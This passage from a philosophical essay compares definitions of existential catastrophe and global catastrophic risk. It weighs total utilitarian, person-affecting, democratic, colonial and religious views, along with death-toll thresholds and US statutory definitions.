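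On mind uploading, 54% of respondents thought that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital copy would die, and 27% thought the person would survive. If the majority is right, people alive today could not live on as software, which removes part of Bostrom's argument aimed at person-affecting theorists. The result matters less for his larger estimates of future population, because new digital minds would not have to survive a transfer from a brain, though they would have to be conscious. On that question, 39% leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% leaned against it.

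### What follows from being in a minority

Cremer and Kemp agree with their critics that an unpopular view may be true. They write that representativeness has no bearing on whether the three pillars are right, and Beard and Torres concede the same about the first wave. Opponents of slavery were once a minority in many societies, so counting opinions at the time would have been a bad way to judge who was right.

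Cremer and Kemp base their case on concerns about risk and legitimacy. When nobody knows which moral theory is correct, relying on one of them is a gamble, which in this field affects everyone. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money comes from a few very rich donors. The researchers also have influence outside universities. The UN Secretary-General has used the term "existential risk" in a major report, and a British prime minister has cited Ord.

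Some defenders reply that people with different moral views can specialise. Those who care most about the far future study extinction, those who care most about present poverty work on poverty, and each group does better by its own standards than if every field had the same mixture of views. On this view, total utilitarians would be over-represented in research on existential risk for the same reason that animal lovers are over-represented in veterinary medicine.

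This argument is persuasive for research that makes nobody with different values worse off, such as a study of how to deflect an asteroid. It is less persuasive when a group recommends worldwide surveillance or decides which technologies are worth their dangers. Defenders can answer that such policies still need approval through ordinary politics, where many other interests have a say. That is true in a working democracy, but voters may not realise that an estimate of "existential risk" depends on a contested idea of what a good future is.

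Another reply is that if trillions of people may live after us, the elitists are those who ignore the far future, because they leave most of the people affected without a voice. But future people cannot tell us what they want, so whoever speaks for them has to supply the values. A transhumanist would speak for posthumans who are grateful to exist, and an anarcho-primitivist for foragers who are glad that industry ended. Giving every future person a vote would not settle the matter, because which of these groups ever exists depends partly on whose advice we take.

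Philosophers have also developed methods for acting under moral uncertainty, for instance by weighting each theory's recommendations by one's confidence in it. Cremer and Kemp point out that these methods tend to favour total utilitarianism once the future population is large. Suppose, for example, that someone is 90% confident in a person-affecting view and 10% confident in totalism, and has to choose between saving a billion people now and cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.

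On the person-affecting view, the risk reduction is worth about 80,000 of the eight billion lives at stake, so saving the billion people is far better. A totalist who expects 10^16 future lives values the same reduction at 10^11 lives. Even though the person has only 10% confidence in totalism, weighting the views by confidence makes the risk reduction worth about 10^10 lives, ten times as much as saving a billion people. A researcher who gives weight to every moral theory can therefore still reach the totalist's recommendations.

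The name of the approach is also open to criticism. Calling ideas utopian usually implies that they are naive, and it suggests a confidence about technology that many of these writers lack. Ord, for example, estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe and attributes most of it to human technology. "Total utilitarianism" is a better term to use in an argument because readers can check whether a definition depends on it.

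Cremer and Kemp have said they agree with parts of all three positions. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalls that by 2021 she and Kemp thought much of the field's methodology "made no sense" and hoped their criticism would make room for other approaches.

### Open and hidden values

Cremer and Kemp praise Bostrom's definition for making clear that he values technological maturity, which lets readers reject his conclusions for that reason. They argue that attempts at neutrality can hide values instead of removing them, because researchers who use abstract, seemingly neutral terms such as "potential" and "expected value" may bring in moral assumptions without noticing.

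Numbers make this worse because they look like measurements. A researcher who reports the expected value of preventing an asteroid strike must already have decided what is valuable. An official who reads only the result cannot tell whether it would change if the researcher gave less weight to people who do not yet exist.

Their main example is Ord's treatment of artificial intelligence. *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, but its policy recommendations favour research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that Ord's hopes for the future explain this. They note that researchers in the field are often willing to restrict dangerous biological experiments. This may be because biological research is easier to control, or because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments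 that make viruses more dangerous are not.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the example does not prove it. Someone with no interest in posthumans might also favour safety research because they expect some government or company to build advanced AI whatever others decide. Cremer and Kemp answer that countries have sometimes given up a powerful technology. After the United States used weather modification in the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned its hostile use, and research seems to have declined. Two people with identical values could still disagree about whether countries could give up AI in the same way, because that depends on politics and economics.

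Researchers can make hidden values explicit without a new definition. Greaves's formula leaves V unspecified, so a researcher who uses it can state which V they have chosen and how the verdict would change under another. People with different ideals could still share the abstract wording, and the values would be as easy to contest as Bostrom's.

Cremer and Kemp also worry that high stakes can make extreme measures seem acceptable. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will destroy civilisation by default. He describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers can send drones or police to stop anyone who seems about to cause a catastrophe. He presents this as a response to a danger that may not exist, but Cremer and Kemp reply that he published in a policy journal and included recommendations. They fear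 that a would-be autocrat could use such arguments.

It is less clear how far the techno-utopian pillars contribute to this danger. Governments have seized emergency powers over much smaller threats, and in Cremer and Kemp's own best example, nuclear war, the fear of extinction was enough to lead the United States to give one person the authority to launch its weapons. Bostrom's definition even allows an argument against his surveillance system that someone who counts only extinction could not make, since a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

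### Separating four questions

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four areas, two ethical and two mainly scientific. The right-hand column of the table shows how each applies to a nuclear war.

| Area | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How good or bad human extinction would be, and why | If the war killed everyone, would the absence of later generations be a further loss? |
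| Existential ethics | The ethics of different forms of society, now and in the far future | Would it matter if the survivors never rebuilt industry? |
| Catastrophic risk | What causes global catastrophes, and how likely they are | How many people would starve after the war? |
| Extinction risk | What makes human extinction more or less likely | Could the famine or its aftermath kill everyone? |

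Cremer and Kemp think scientists can study the two kinds of risk without first settling the ethics. A climate scientist and an agronomist can estimate the famine together even if one is a totalist and the other thinks humanity should die out.

An obvious objection is that choosing what to study is a value judgment. Beard and Torres repeat Bostrom's remark that scholars have published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Anyone who finds this scandalous is relying on a view about what matters. Choosing a threshold for "catastrophic", such as the death of 10% of humanity, is also a value judgment.

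But a value judgment in choosing a question need not affect the answer, any more than a chemist's values affect a test for arsenic. The probability that *Homo sapiens* will be extinct by 2100 does not depend on whether extinction would be bad, whereas the probability that humanity will lose its potential by then depends on what that potential is. The separation therefore works for estimates of extinction, where it removes a real confusion. Cremer and Kemp claim no more than this, since they accept that all risk analysis is partly value-laden and that judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires ethics.

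Cremer and Kemp offer no new definition of existential catastrophe, so the five scenarios fall into different areas. The likelihood of painless extinction (scenario 1) is a question for extinction risk, and its badness is a question for extinction ethics. The gradual arrival of non-human successors (scenario 4) belongs to the same two areas, because they want to study the existing species *Homo sapiens*, which ends in that scenario. Bostrom and Ord would not count it as extinction. The war followed by recovery (scenario 5) is a global catastrophe.

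The proposal's clearest gain is that the lasting low-technology society (scenario 2) is no longer a disaster by definition. It becomes one of many societies whose merits people can debate in existential ethics.

The dictatorship with a small chance of escape (scenario 3) is harder to place. If the takeover kills few people, it is neither an extinction nor a catastrophe as measured by deaths. Existential ethics can explain why it would be terrible, but somebody also has to estimate how likely it is and how it might happen. Cremer and Kemp say that existential ethics should be the basis for defining what researchers now call existential risks, so presumably such estimates would come afterwards. That would add a fifth area, a scientific one whose subject depends on an ethical judgment.

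Their suggestion to start with dystopias that most theories of value reject is the natural way to fill the gap. Beard and Torres expect wide agreement on what such a world would contain, including intense pain, ignorance, loneliness, oppression, war and genocide. Scenario 3 would qualify, but Ord's world with one permanent fundamentalist religion might not, because its inhabitants may be healthy, peaceful and happy. Someone also has to decide which theories to consult and how many count as "most". The resulting list would cover the clearest cases and leave the disputed ones to existential ethics.

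### Deciding by deliberation

Cremer and Kemp want the disputed cases to be decided democratically. They follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who takes democracy to mean that a diverse group of people with equal power deliberate and then combine their preferences, for example by voting. Citizens' assemblies would hear from experts and judge proposed policies before governments adopted them. They think this should begin now because humanity cannot wait for Ord's Long Reflection.

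Cremer and Kemp argue that diverse groups reason better. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. This finding supports wider participation in estimating risks, where there is a right answer. It gives less support to voting on whether a low-technology future would be a tragedy, because people may disagree about that even after sharing everything they know.

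They also see democracy as a safeguard. Voters are unlikely to accept policies that might kill them, and Cremer and Kemp think it almost inconceivable that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the chance of an intergalactic civilisation. Bostrom's arithmetic could justify that sacrifice. This is a strong argument for democracy as a check on extreme measures, and it requires only that voters can refuse such measures, not that they are right about the far future.

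Deliberation does not remove value judgments from the definition, though. Whoever organises an assembly has to choose its members, who cannot include animals or future people, as well as its experts and its opening question. "Which disasters should we prevent?" invites different answers from "Which future should we aim for?" If the members vote that permanent technological stagnation is acceptable, their judgment about humanity's potential will be just as contestable as Bostrom's, although many more people will have helped make it.

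### One humanity or many worlds

Cremer and Kemp want more people to take part in deciding humanity's future. Other critics doubt that humanity is a single subject with one potential to protect. In *Calamity Theory*, Woods and Schuster describe the field as a mixture of utilitarian ethics, statistical risk analysis and advocacy of a transhuman future.

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book, complains that nobody in the field has asked what "existential" means. Existentialist philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir start from the life of a particular person who has a body, depends on others and will die. From this starting point, the risks that matter are concrete ones such as colonialism, racism and poverty, which threaten some people much more than others. The chapter argues that Bostrom treats the human condition itself as the danger, so that remaining merely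 human would count as a failure.

The complaint about the word "existential" is weak, because the word can mean "concerning existence" without referring to existentialism. The complaint about Bostrom is stronger. If mortality and dependence give human life much of its meaning, then humanity would not obviously lose anything by never escaping them. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a technologically mature humanity could choose to stay as it is, but never acquiring that choice would still count as a catastrophe.

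But people outside Silicon Valley also want to change the human condition. The same chapter discusses the philosopher Ray Brassier, who draws on Marxism and questions whether it is reasonable to accept birth, suffering and death as given. He wants to remake human life for the sake of justice and freedom from want. Woods and Schuster object that this still puts human interests above the rest of nature, but the example counts against treating transhumanist values as merely the outlook of rich technologists.

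The chapter also discusses the critic Claire Colebrook's charge that Bostrom makes intelligence the thing worth saving. On this reading, the end of intelligent life counts as extinction, while the destruction of a people is "merely" genocide. Colebrook connects this view to a long history of violence by groups who thought themselves more intelligent than their victims.

Bostrom's definition does not rank human groups, since every human population meets his standard for "intelligent". But Colebrook is right that it does not count the destruction of one people as an existential catastrophe if the rest of humanity goes on to flourish. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not greatly changed the total of human happiness and suffering or decided the long-term fate of the species. Beard and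 Torres apply the phrase to genocides as well as to wars and famines.

Writers on colonialism such as Kyle Whyte, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury hold that some worlds have already ended. A world in this sense is a way of life, including its language, institutions and ties to a place. A people who lost all of these to colonisation might find it strange to hear that the great catastrophe lies in the future. On Bostrom's scales, the destruction of a Native American nation would be terminal in intensity, because nothing could restore what was lost, but local in scope.

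A defender of the global category can say that "local" describes how far a disaster reaches, not how much its victims matter. The category marks a practical difference because after a local disaster, however complete, people elsewhere can take in survivors, remember the dead and try to prevent a repetition. Descendants may also revive a language or recover land, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to do any of these things.

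The defender can also give up the idea of a single human potential. Extinction would end every people's future, so an Anishinaabe elder and a Californian transhumanist both have reason to prevent it, even if they disagree about what humanity is for. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that destroys the prospects of all peoples, and the concept would be based on what their different hopes have in common.

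This seems the best answer available, and it works well for extinction and for a tyranny that oppresses everyone. It does not justify always putting global disasters ahead of local ones, as anyone who followed maxipok in all their charitable work would do. It also does not cover futures in which some peoples flourish and others disappear. Suppose one prosperous culture gradually absorbs all the others without killing anyone, then reaches technological maturity and uses it well by its own standards. Some peoples have fulfilled their prospects and others have lost theirs, so whether humanity has suffered a catastrophe depends on how much the lost ways of life were worth.

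## Human extinction as the whole definition

A thin definition of existential catastrophe could count human extinction and nothing else. Extinction is the obvious basis for such a definition because it would end everyone's hopes, however much those hopes differ. The definition avoids the words "desirable" and "potential", so people would not need to agree on what a good future contains before deciding which events count. But it needs several changes before it fits the events people worry about, and each change depends on a judgment about what matters.

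### Repairing the definition

Greaves first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Biologists could apply this definition without considering whether extinction would be good or bad. They might disagree about when a slowly changing population had become a new species, but that dispute would be about classification rather than value.

Since humanity must end some day, Greaves adds "premature" to the definition. An extinction is premature only if it comes before some proper time for humanity to end, and we can't determine that time from the facts. Health statisticians often treat a death before the age of 75 as premature. That makes premature deaths easy to count, but someone first had to decide how long people can reasonably hope to live.

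One possible standard for when human extinction would be premature is the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so an extinction 800,000 years from now would not be premature. A totalist would reject this limit, because the years after it could contain just as many good lives. Another standard is the last moment at which anyone could physically survive, but then almost any extinction would be premature, even that of a contented humanity after a trillion years. Bostrom's standard is technological maturity and Ord's is the fulfilment of humanity's potential. Both bring back the disputes that a thin definition is meant to avoid. A fixed date such as 2200 would be easy to apply, but choosing it would mean deciding which generations to protect.

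Greaves next replaces "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life". She thinks that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if humans are replaced by successors with the properties that make humans special. These properties are a high capacity for well-being and, separately, intelligence, which has allowed humans to raise their numbers and living standards and gives them alone a realistic chance of settling other planets. Choosing these properties and treating species as unimportant is a value judgment. Someone who cares about human beings in particular, as parents care about their own children, has no reason to accept this change to the definition. Whether a being is intelligent or sentient is a question of fact, though one that is hard to answer about machines.

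Requiring intelligence is a further choice. If humans died out and elephants lived happily for another fifty million years, the Earth would still have sentient life, but this wording would count the event as an extinction. Greaves's point about larger populations and better lives explains why intelligence might matter so much, but it appeals most to people who think additional good lives make the world better.

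If people settled other planets before the Earth became uninhabitable, their departure would not be a catastrophe, because location has no moral importance in itself. But if the survival of intelligent life anywhere in the universe were enough to avoid a catastrophe, human extinction would not count as one as long as a distant alien civilisation existed. Greaves therefore makes a last revision, to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

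Non-human successors (scenario 4) show how much these changes matter. In the original scenario, the successors are conscious and may be either machines or a new species. The table separates those two cases and adds two variants. It also includes a wording that Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, the end of the existence of "our descendants". Each cell shows whether an extinction has occurred.

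| Who replaces humans | The human species | Our descendants | Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious species that evolved from humans | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious machines that humans built | Yes | Only if machines are not descendants | No |
| Intelligent machines without experiences | Yes | Only if machines are not descendants | Yes |
| Conscious aliens who arrive from elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

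Under the final wording, conscious machines can make up for the loss of humanity but aliens cannot. It is hard to see why, if the aliens flourish here exactly as the machines would have. One answer is that the aliens would have flourished somewhere else anyway, so their arrival adds nothing. But that answer depends on comparing amounts of value, which using the word "extinction" was supposed to make unnecessary.

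Greaves acknowledges in a footnote that something more basic than intelligence and sentience is at stake, namely the existence of large numbers of beings with high well-being throughout the long future. If machines without experiences replaced humanity and then created such beings, she thinks the takeover need not be a catastrophe, even though intelligent, sentient life from Earth would have died out in the meantime. Her repaired definition therefore approximates a standard of value that many people would dispute.

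She still classes definitions based on premature extinction as purely descriptive. That is reasonable for "intelligent" and "sentient", because people with opposite values could apply both words in the same way, but it is harder to accept for "premature" unless someone specifies a date.

### Events that leave survivors

A permanent dictatorship is not an extinction, so scenario 3 is not an existential catastrophe under this definition, even if the chance of escape falls to zero. The definition also excludes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and, in another example from Greaves, extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction forward.

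The climate example should trouble even people who care only about the number of good lives. If the Earth could support only 80 million people instead of eight billion, and humanity lasted just as long, 99% of future lives would never happen. A totalist would regard this as almost as bad as extinction, but it would not be an existential catastrophe under a definition that includes only extinction.

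The number of survivors also matters. In Finneron-Burns's case of the last man and woman, a total utilitarian would prefer two happy lives to none, but most people would probably see little point in the pair's survival. If two people are too few to count as humanity, the definition needs a minimum number, and Finneron-Burns compares finding one to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. The difficulty suggests that people care about what a population can do as well as whether it exists.

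Painless extinction (scenario 1) is the only one of the five scenarios that clearly counts as an existential catastrophe on every wording of the definition. The war followed by recovery (scenario 5) does not count on any wording. The lasting low-technology society (scenario 2) goes extinct after a billion years, so its classification depends on the meaning of "premature". If the cut-off is the year 2200, the society avoids an existential catastrophe. If the cut-off is technological maturity, the society suffers one when the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

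These omissions become dangerous when people assume the definition covers every disaster worth preventing. They would be harmless if people used it only to study extinction.

### Why extinction would be bad

Torres separates *going extinct*, the process by which humanity dies out, from *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. Two people might agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be bad, one only because eight billion people would suffer and lose the rest of their lives, and the other also because there would be no later generations.

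For a totalist, nearly all the loss from human extinction is the loss of future lives. Bostrom estimates that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future, and the present population is less than a millionth of that number. The timing of those lives makes no difference in itself. A totalist would consider trillions of happy people living at once, followed by extinction, as good as the same lives spread over a million years.

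The philosopher Johann Frick thinks that comparison omits the value humanity has for its own sake. As Finneron-Burns explains, Frick attributes this value to capacities such as language, moral understanding and a sense of history. We can value something in this way and want it to last without wanting more of it, just as we can want to preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting to build another. Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest, whose trees die and need replacing. Frick's view therefore gives us a reason to create some new people but does not specify how many.

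The philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted by Finneron-Burns, describes people who care less about the sum of happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements probably lie in the future. On this view, a virus that left everyone alive but unable to reason would be just as bad.

On a person-affecting view, a painless extinction this year would be bad only because it would kill people now alive. A violent one would also cause them pain and terror. Contractualists, who ask whether we can justify our conduct to each person it affects, can reach a similar conclusion. Finneron-Burns argues on contractualist grounds that extinction can be wrong because it kills existing people or harms them physically or psychologically, but not because it prevents future births.

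Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, respond to this argument and to a similar one by Frick. They trace both to the assumption that people who never exist have no claim on us to bring them into existence. If that is right, causing extinction is less wrong than many people have thought, though killing eight billion people would still be wrong.

A slow, voluntary extinction separates these views more clearly than a pandemic does. If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation grew old in comfort, with machines to care for it, a totalist would find this nearly as bad as a sudden extinction this year. Someone with a person-affecting view might see nothing wrong with it, as long as the last people were not lonely or in despair. Both would have to call it an extinction, and perhaps a premature one, but only the totalist would have a strong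 reason to try to persuade people to have children.

Some people think that being extinct could be an improvement. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* contrasts Parfit, who thought our descendants might make the future very good, with the philosopher David Benatar, who writes that it would be "better, all things considered, if there were no more people". One possible reason for preferring extinction is the weight a person gives to suffering. A future with a thousand happy lives for every miserable one may look excellent to a totalist, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering may prefer an empty world.

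A related argument starts from the common belief that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy life does not make it better. If happy lives add no value, even a small number of miserable ones seems to make the future worse than no future at all. Mogensen denies that this asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children. One reply to the argument is that happy lives are hard to compare with non-existence, rather than worth exactly zero, so a little misery need not make the future worse than no future.

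Concern for animals can lead a totalist to welcome human extinction without any change in moral theory. If human lives add 8 units of well-being a year and people's treatment of other animals removes 10, each extra year of human existence lowers the total by 2 units. If the harm to animals falls to 5 units, each extra year raises the total by 3. Totalists who disagree about extinction on these grounds disagree mostly about how animals feel and how people will treat them, but a totalist and a person-affecting theorist can agree on all such facts and still disagree about extinction.

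Agreement that extinction would be bad depends on how it happens. It is widest for sudden, violent extinction in the near future, which would kill people who want to live, and much narrower for voluntary decline or peaceful replacement by successors. Even someone who thinks an empty world would be better can oppose mass killing, because many moral theories forbid killing people to improve the world. Cremer and Kemp accept that theories concerned with civilisation's virtues, or with duties between generations, can give reasons to prevent extinction, but they deny that these reasons also support strong longtermism.

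### Agreeing on the events or on how bad they are

Because "extinction" is a descriptive term, people can agree on which events count as extinction and still dispute how bad they are. With an evaluative definition, they agree that any existential catastrophe is bad but can dispute which events count as one. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either approach.

This seems right for discussion among philosophers, since the disagreement has to appear somewhere and either arrangement lets people examine it. Political agreement has a different purpose, because governments have to decide on particular actions and often need to do so without settling why those actions are worthwhile.

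Suppose a programme would reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by one in a million. For someone who counts only the present population, it saves 8,000 lives on average, worth $8 billion at $1 million a life. For a totalist who expects 10^16 future lives, it saves ten billion, which at the same price are worth far more than the world produces in a year. If the programme costs $1 billion, both can vote for it without discussing population ethics. If it costs $1 trillion, only the totalist would consider it worth the money, even if both define existential catastrophe as human extinction.

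A treaty with an evaluative definition would run into trouble much earlier. Two governments might both promise to prevent the "destruction of humanity's potential", one believing that religion fulfils that potential and the other that religion suppresses it. They would agree that the outcome is bad but would have promised to prevent different things. A descriptive wording therefore works better for political purposes, as long as the parties want to prevent the events it names and the action they are considering places a small enough burden on each of them.

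Governments may find it easy to agree on extinction partly because the term does not restrict how they treat the living. A dictator who hopes to rule the world forever could sign a treaty against extinction and keep it. Signatories may also agree on the wording without agreeing on what it covers. One may think that conscious machines would continue humanity, while another thinks that their arrival would be the extinction the treaty was meant to prevent.

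### "Extinction risk" in practice

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend a definition based on expected value for unusual cases, but they advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that term will do. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, they argue that "existential risk" is jargon, whereas everyone understands extinction, and that the competing definitions usually agree about what counts as an existential risk. This is good advice for discussing an asteroid strike, but "extinction risk" would be misleading in a study of artificial intelligence that includes permanent dictatorship in its estimates.

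Torres tentatively recommends choosing a definition to suit the audience. For the public, Torres favours "human extinction or civilizational collapse", which covers one of the main cases that extinction alone leaves out. For establishing the field as a scientific and philosophical subject, Torres thinks a significant loss of expected value may work best. Public warnings and technical papers do have different purposes, but using two definitions makes it easier to repeat an estimate to the other audience without saying which definition it used. If a researcher estimates a 10% chance of a large loss of expected value, and half of that comes from dictatorship, it would be wrong to tell the public that there is a 10% chance of extinction or collapse.

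Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, keep the word "existential" but focus on extinction. They examine how technical research on AI could improve humanity's "long-term prospects for survival as a species". They focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They say computer scientists can have a more focused discussion when they are all considering a clear and important outcome. They do not argue that existential safety should override other ethical priorities.

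That concreteness lets researchers count extinctions. Critch and Krueger observe that nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's law of succession, a simple statistical rule, estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2). With *n* = 100, the chance of a natural extinction in the next century is 1/102, or about 1%, which they treat as an upper estimate. The method has limits, since anyone who does the calculation must belong to a species that has survived. But to make a similar count for "lost potential", researchers would first have to decide whether the rise of farming, or of colonial empires, was a case of it.

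Critch and Krueger's focus on extinction also affects how they classify other harms. They list the economic displacement and enfeeblement of humans among "hazardous social conditions" in their discussion of scenarios that create risk. Someone who values human control over the future for its own sake might call permanent enfeeblement a catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

The most prominent use of the extinction-only wording is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its signatories called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a former president of Estonia, and philosophers, economists,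 and climate and nuclear scientists. Meta's leaders had not signed.

The statement was deliberately short. According to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the short statement was meant to "open up discussion". A longer text would have had to explain why extinction is bad, how likely it is, or what governments should do, and each addition might have put off some signatories.

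The signatures show that people from many professions would endorse making the risk a priority, but not that they share a view of the far future. The sentence they signed does not specify *human* extinction, though the press release makes clear that this is the concern. Someone who hopes that conscious machines will one day replace us and someone who dreads the idea could both have signed in good faith. "Extinction" may be a descriptive word, but calling its prevention a global priority is a value judgment about what the world should do.

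### The Vatican on survival and transhumanism

The Catholic Church is a useful test of whether people who reject a posthuman future can share the concern about extinction. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) is a doctrinal note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved. In its discussion of warfare, the note reports some AI researchers' fear that machines capable of large-scale destruction pose an "existential risk". It says this danger "demands serious attention", but calls the misuse of AI by malicious people a more immediate concern.

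The Vatican rejects transhumanism in the same document. In a note, it distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists, who think technology will eventually produce beings that are no longer truly human. It objects that both groups treat the body as an obstacle, whereas human dignity belongs to a person who is an inseparable unity of body and soul.

The Vatican's concern for human survival is clear evidence that such concern does not require hope for a posthuman future. The Vatican bases it on the dignity and intrinsic value of human life, not on the number of happy beings who might exist later. Others also look beyond well-being. Greaves cites work on whether extinction would be enormously bad from the perspective of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whom the Vatican's document often quotes.

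The agreement is limited because the Vatican uses "existential risk" for threats to the survival of "entire regions" as well as of humanity. The Vatican would also be unlikely to accept Greaves's repaired definition as a description of what we should protect. Under that definition, the replacement of humans by intelligent, sentient machines would not count as extinction, even though the embodied human persons whose dignity concerns the Church would all be gone.

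Pope Leo XIV kept the emphasis on persons in his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), whose subject is "safeguarding the human person". Someone with that aim has good reason to join a transhumanist in preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone. But in scenario 4, where the successors arrive peacefully and flourish, the two would probably disagree about whether there was anything to prevent.

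## Death tolls, damage thresholds and lists of outcomes

A definition limited to extinction leaves out every disaster that some people survive. Researchers and lawmakers have tried to include such disasters without relying on words like "value" or "potential". Some count deaths or damage, and others list the outcomes they want to prevent.

### Counting deaths

Researchers usually define a global catastrophe by the loss of a large share of humanity. Cremer and Kemp give 10% as an example, which today would be about 800 million people. They note that most such definitions cover the great disasters of the past, including the Black Death.

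Cremer and Kemp complain that definitions based on potential or expected value don't specify how severe a loss has to be or how likely it has to be to last, so researchers may be unable to reproduce each other's results. A death toll is easier to reproduce. It also requires less foresight, because researchers can count deaths without knowing whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's long-term course, which Cremer and Kemp call "one of the great unanswered questions of history".

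A usable definition based on death tolls has to count only the deaths that an event causes within some period. About 60 million people die every year anyway, so ordinary deaths reach 800 million, about 10% of the world's population, in roughly 13 years. The threshold can be either a share of the population or a fixed number of deaths. A plague that killed 40 million people would meet the 10% threshold in a world of 400 million, but would kill only half of one percent of the population today. People who think every life counts equally may prefer a fixed number, while those who care about whether societies can keep functioning may prefer a share.

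A death toll doesn't reflect what happens to the survivors. If two wars each kill half of humanity, and civilisation recovers after only one of them, both wars have the same death toll. A death toll can even fail to register an extinction, because if a virus made everyone infertile and had no other effect, humanity would die out in about a century without any extra deaths.

### Kent's argument

The physicist Adrian Kent defended counting lives in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), which he first circulated in 2000 and later revised. The paper examines the fear that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Some also argued from astronomical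 evidence that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit safe.

Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population, then six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He argues that nobody would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of an enormous loss is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected size. The true risk might well have been zero, but the astronomical limit alone was not reassuring.

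Kent then considers the objection that people value things other than survival, since many take risks for pleasure. He replies that risk policy counts lives because the value placed on survival "seems to be more widely shared and more strongly held than most". He concedes that a death count cannot represent everything people care about, but sees no consensus on any other basis for policy.

This is a good reason to count deaths but a weaker reason to count only deaths, because nearly everyone also thinks enslaving or torturing people is terrible. Kent does not need a threshold between catastrophes and lesser disasters, because he can compare any two risks by their expected deaths.

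Counting lives requires deciding whose lives to count. Kent starts from British policy on nuclear waste, which he interprets as ruling out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applied consistently to an event that would kill everyone, this policy allows a risk of no more than about 10^-15 per year. Kent then adds future people. If ten billion people at a time live for a century each, and humanity lasts another billion years, there will be 10^17 future lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the acceptable risk falls to about 10^-22 per year.

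Kent thinks future lives matter as much as present ones but calls this view controversial. He asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. The immediate death tolls are nearly equal, so people who answer yes must place great weight on future generations. Kent does not know which answer most people would give, and thinks policy should follow the majority. A 10% threshold avoids the question by putting both events in the same category.

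### The federal definitions

The US Congress defined existential risk and global catastrophic risk separately in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

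Philosophers tend to define existential catastrophe by value and global catastrophe by a count. The Act does the reverse. Its definition of existential risk is descriptive, while its definition of global catastrophic risk contains no number and depends on several judgments. For example, deciding whether an event would "set back" civilisation requires a view of what counts as progress, and Torres's transhumanist and anarcho-primitivist would disagree about that.

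The U.S. Congress also defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" as a single term, covering threats that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". An earlier Senate text referred to harm "at the global scale" and to threats that could "lead to human extinction", but the enacted definition contains neither phrase. Extinction presumably still qualifies as significant harm to civilisation, but the collapse of one country's power grid might also meet the definition, even if it doesn't threaten civilisation.

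The definitions matter because the government must use them in a report every ten years. The U.S. Code requires the report to include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of how likely the events are and how bad their consequences would be. In an assessment prepared under the Act for the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) cover artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Because these are causes rather than outcomes, a worldwide dictatorship would be included only as a result of one of them. They justify the work by the "long-term survival and flourishing of humanity", a broader aim than avoiding extinction.

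### The thresholds in California and New York

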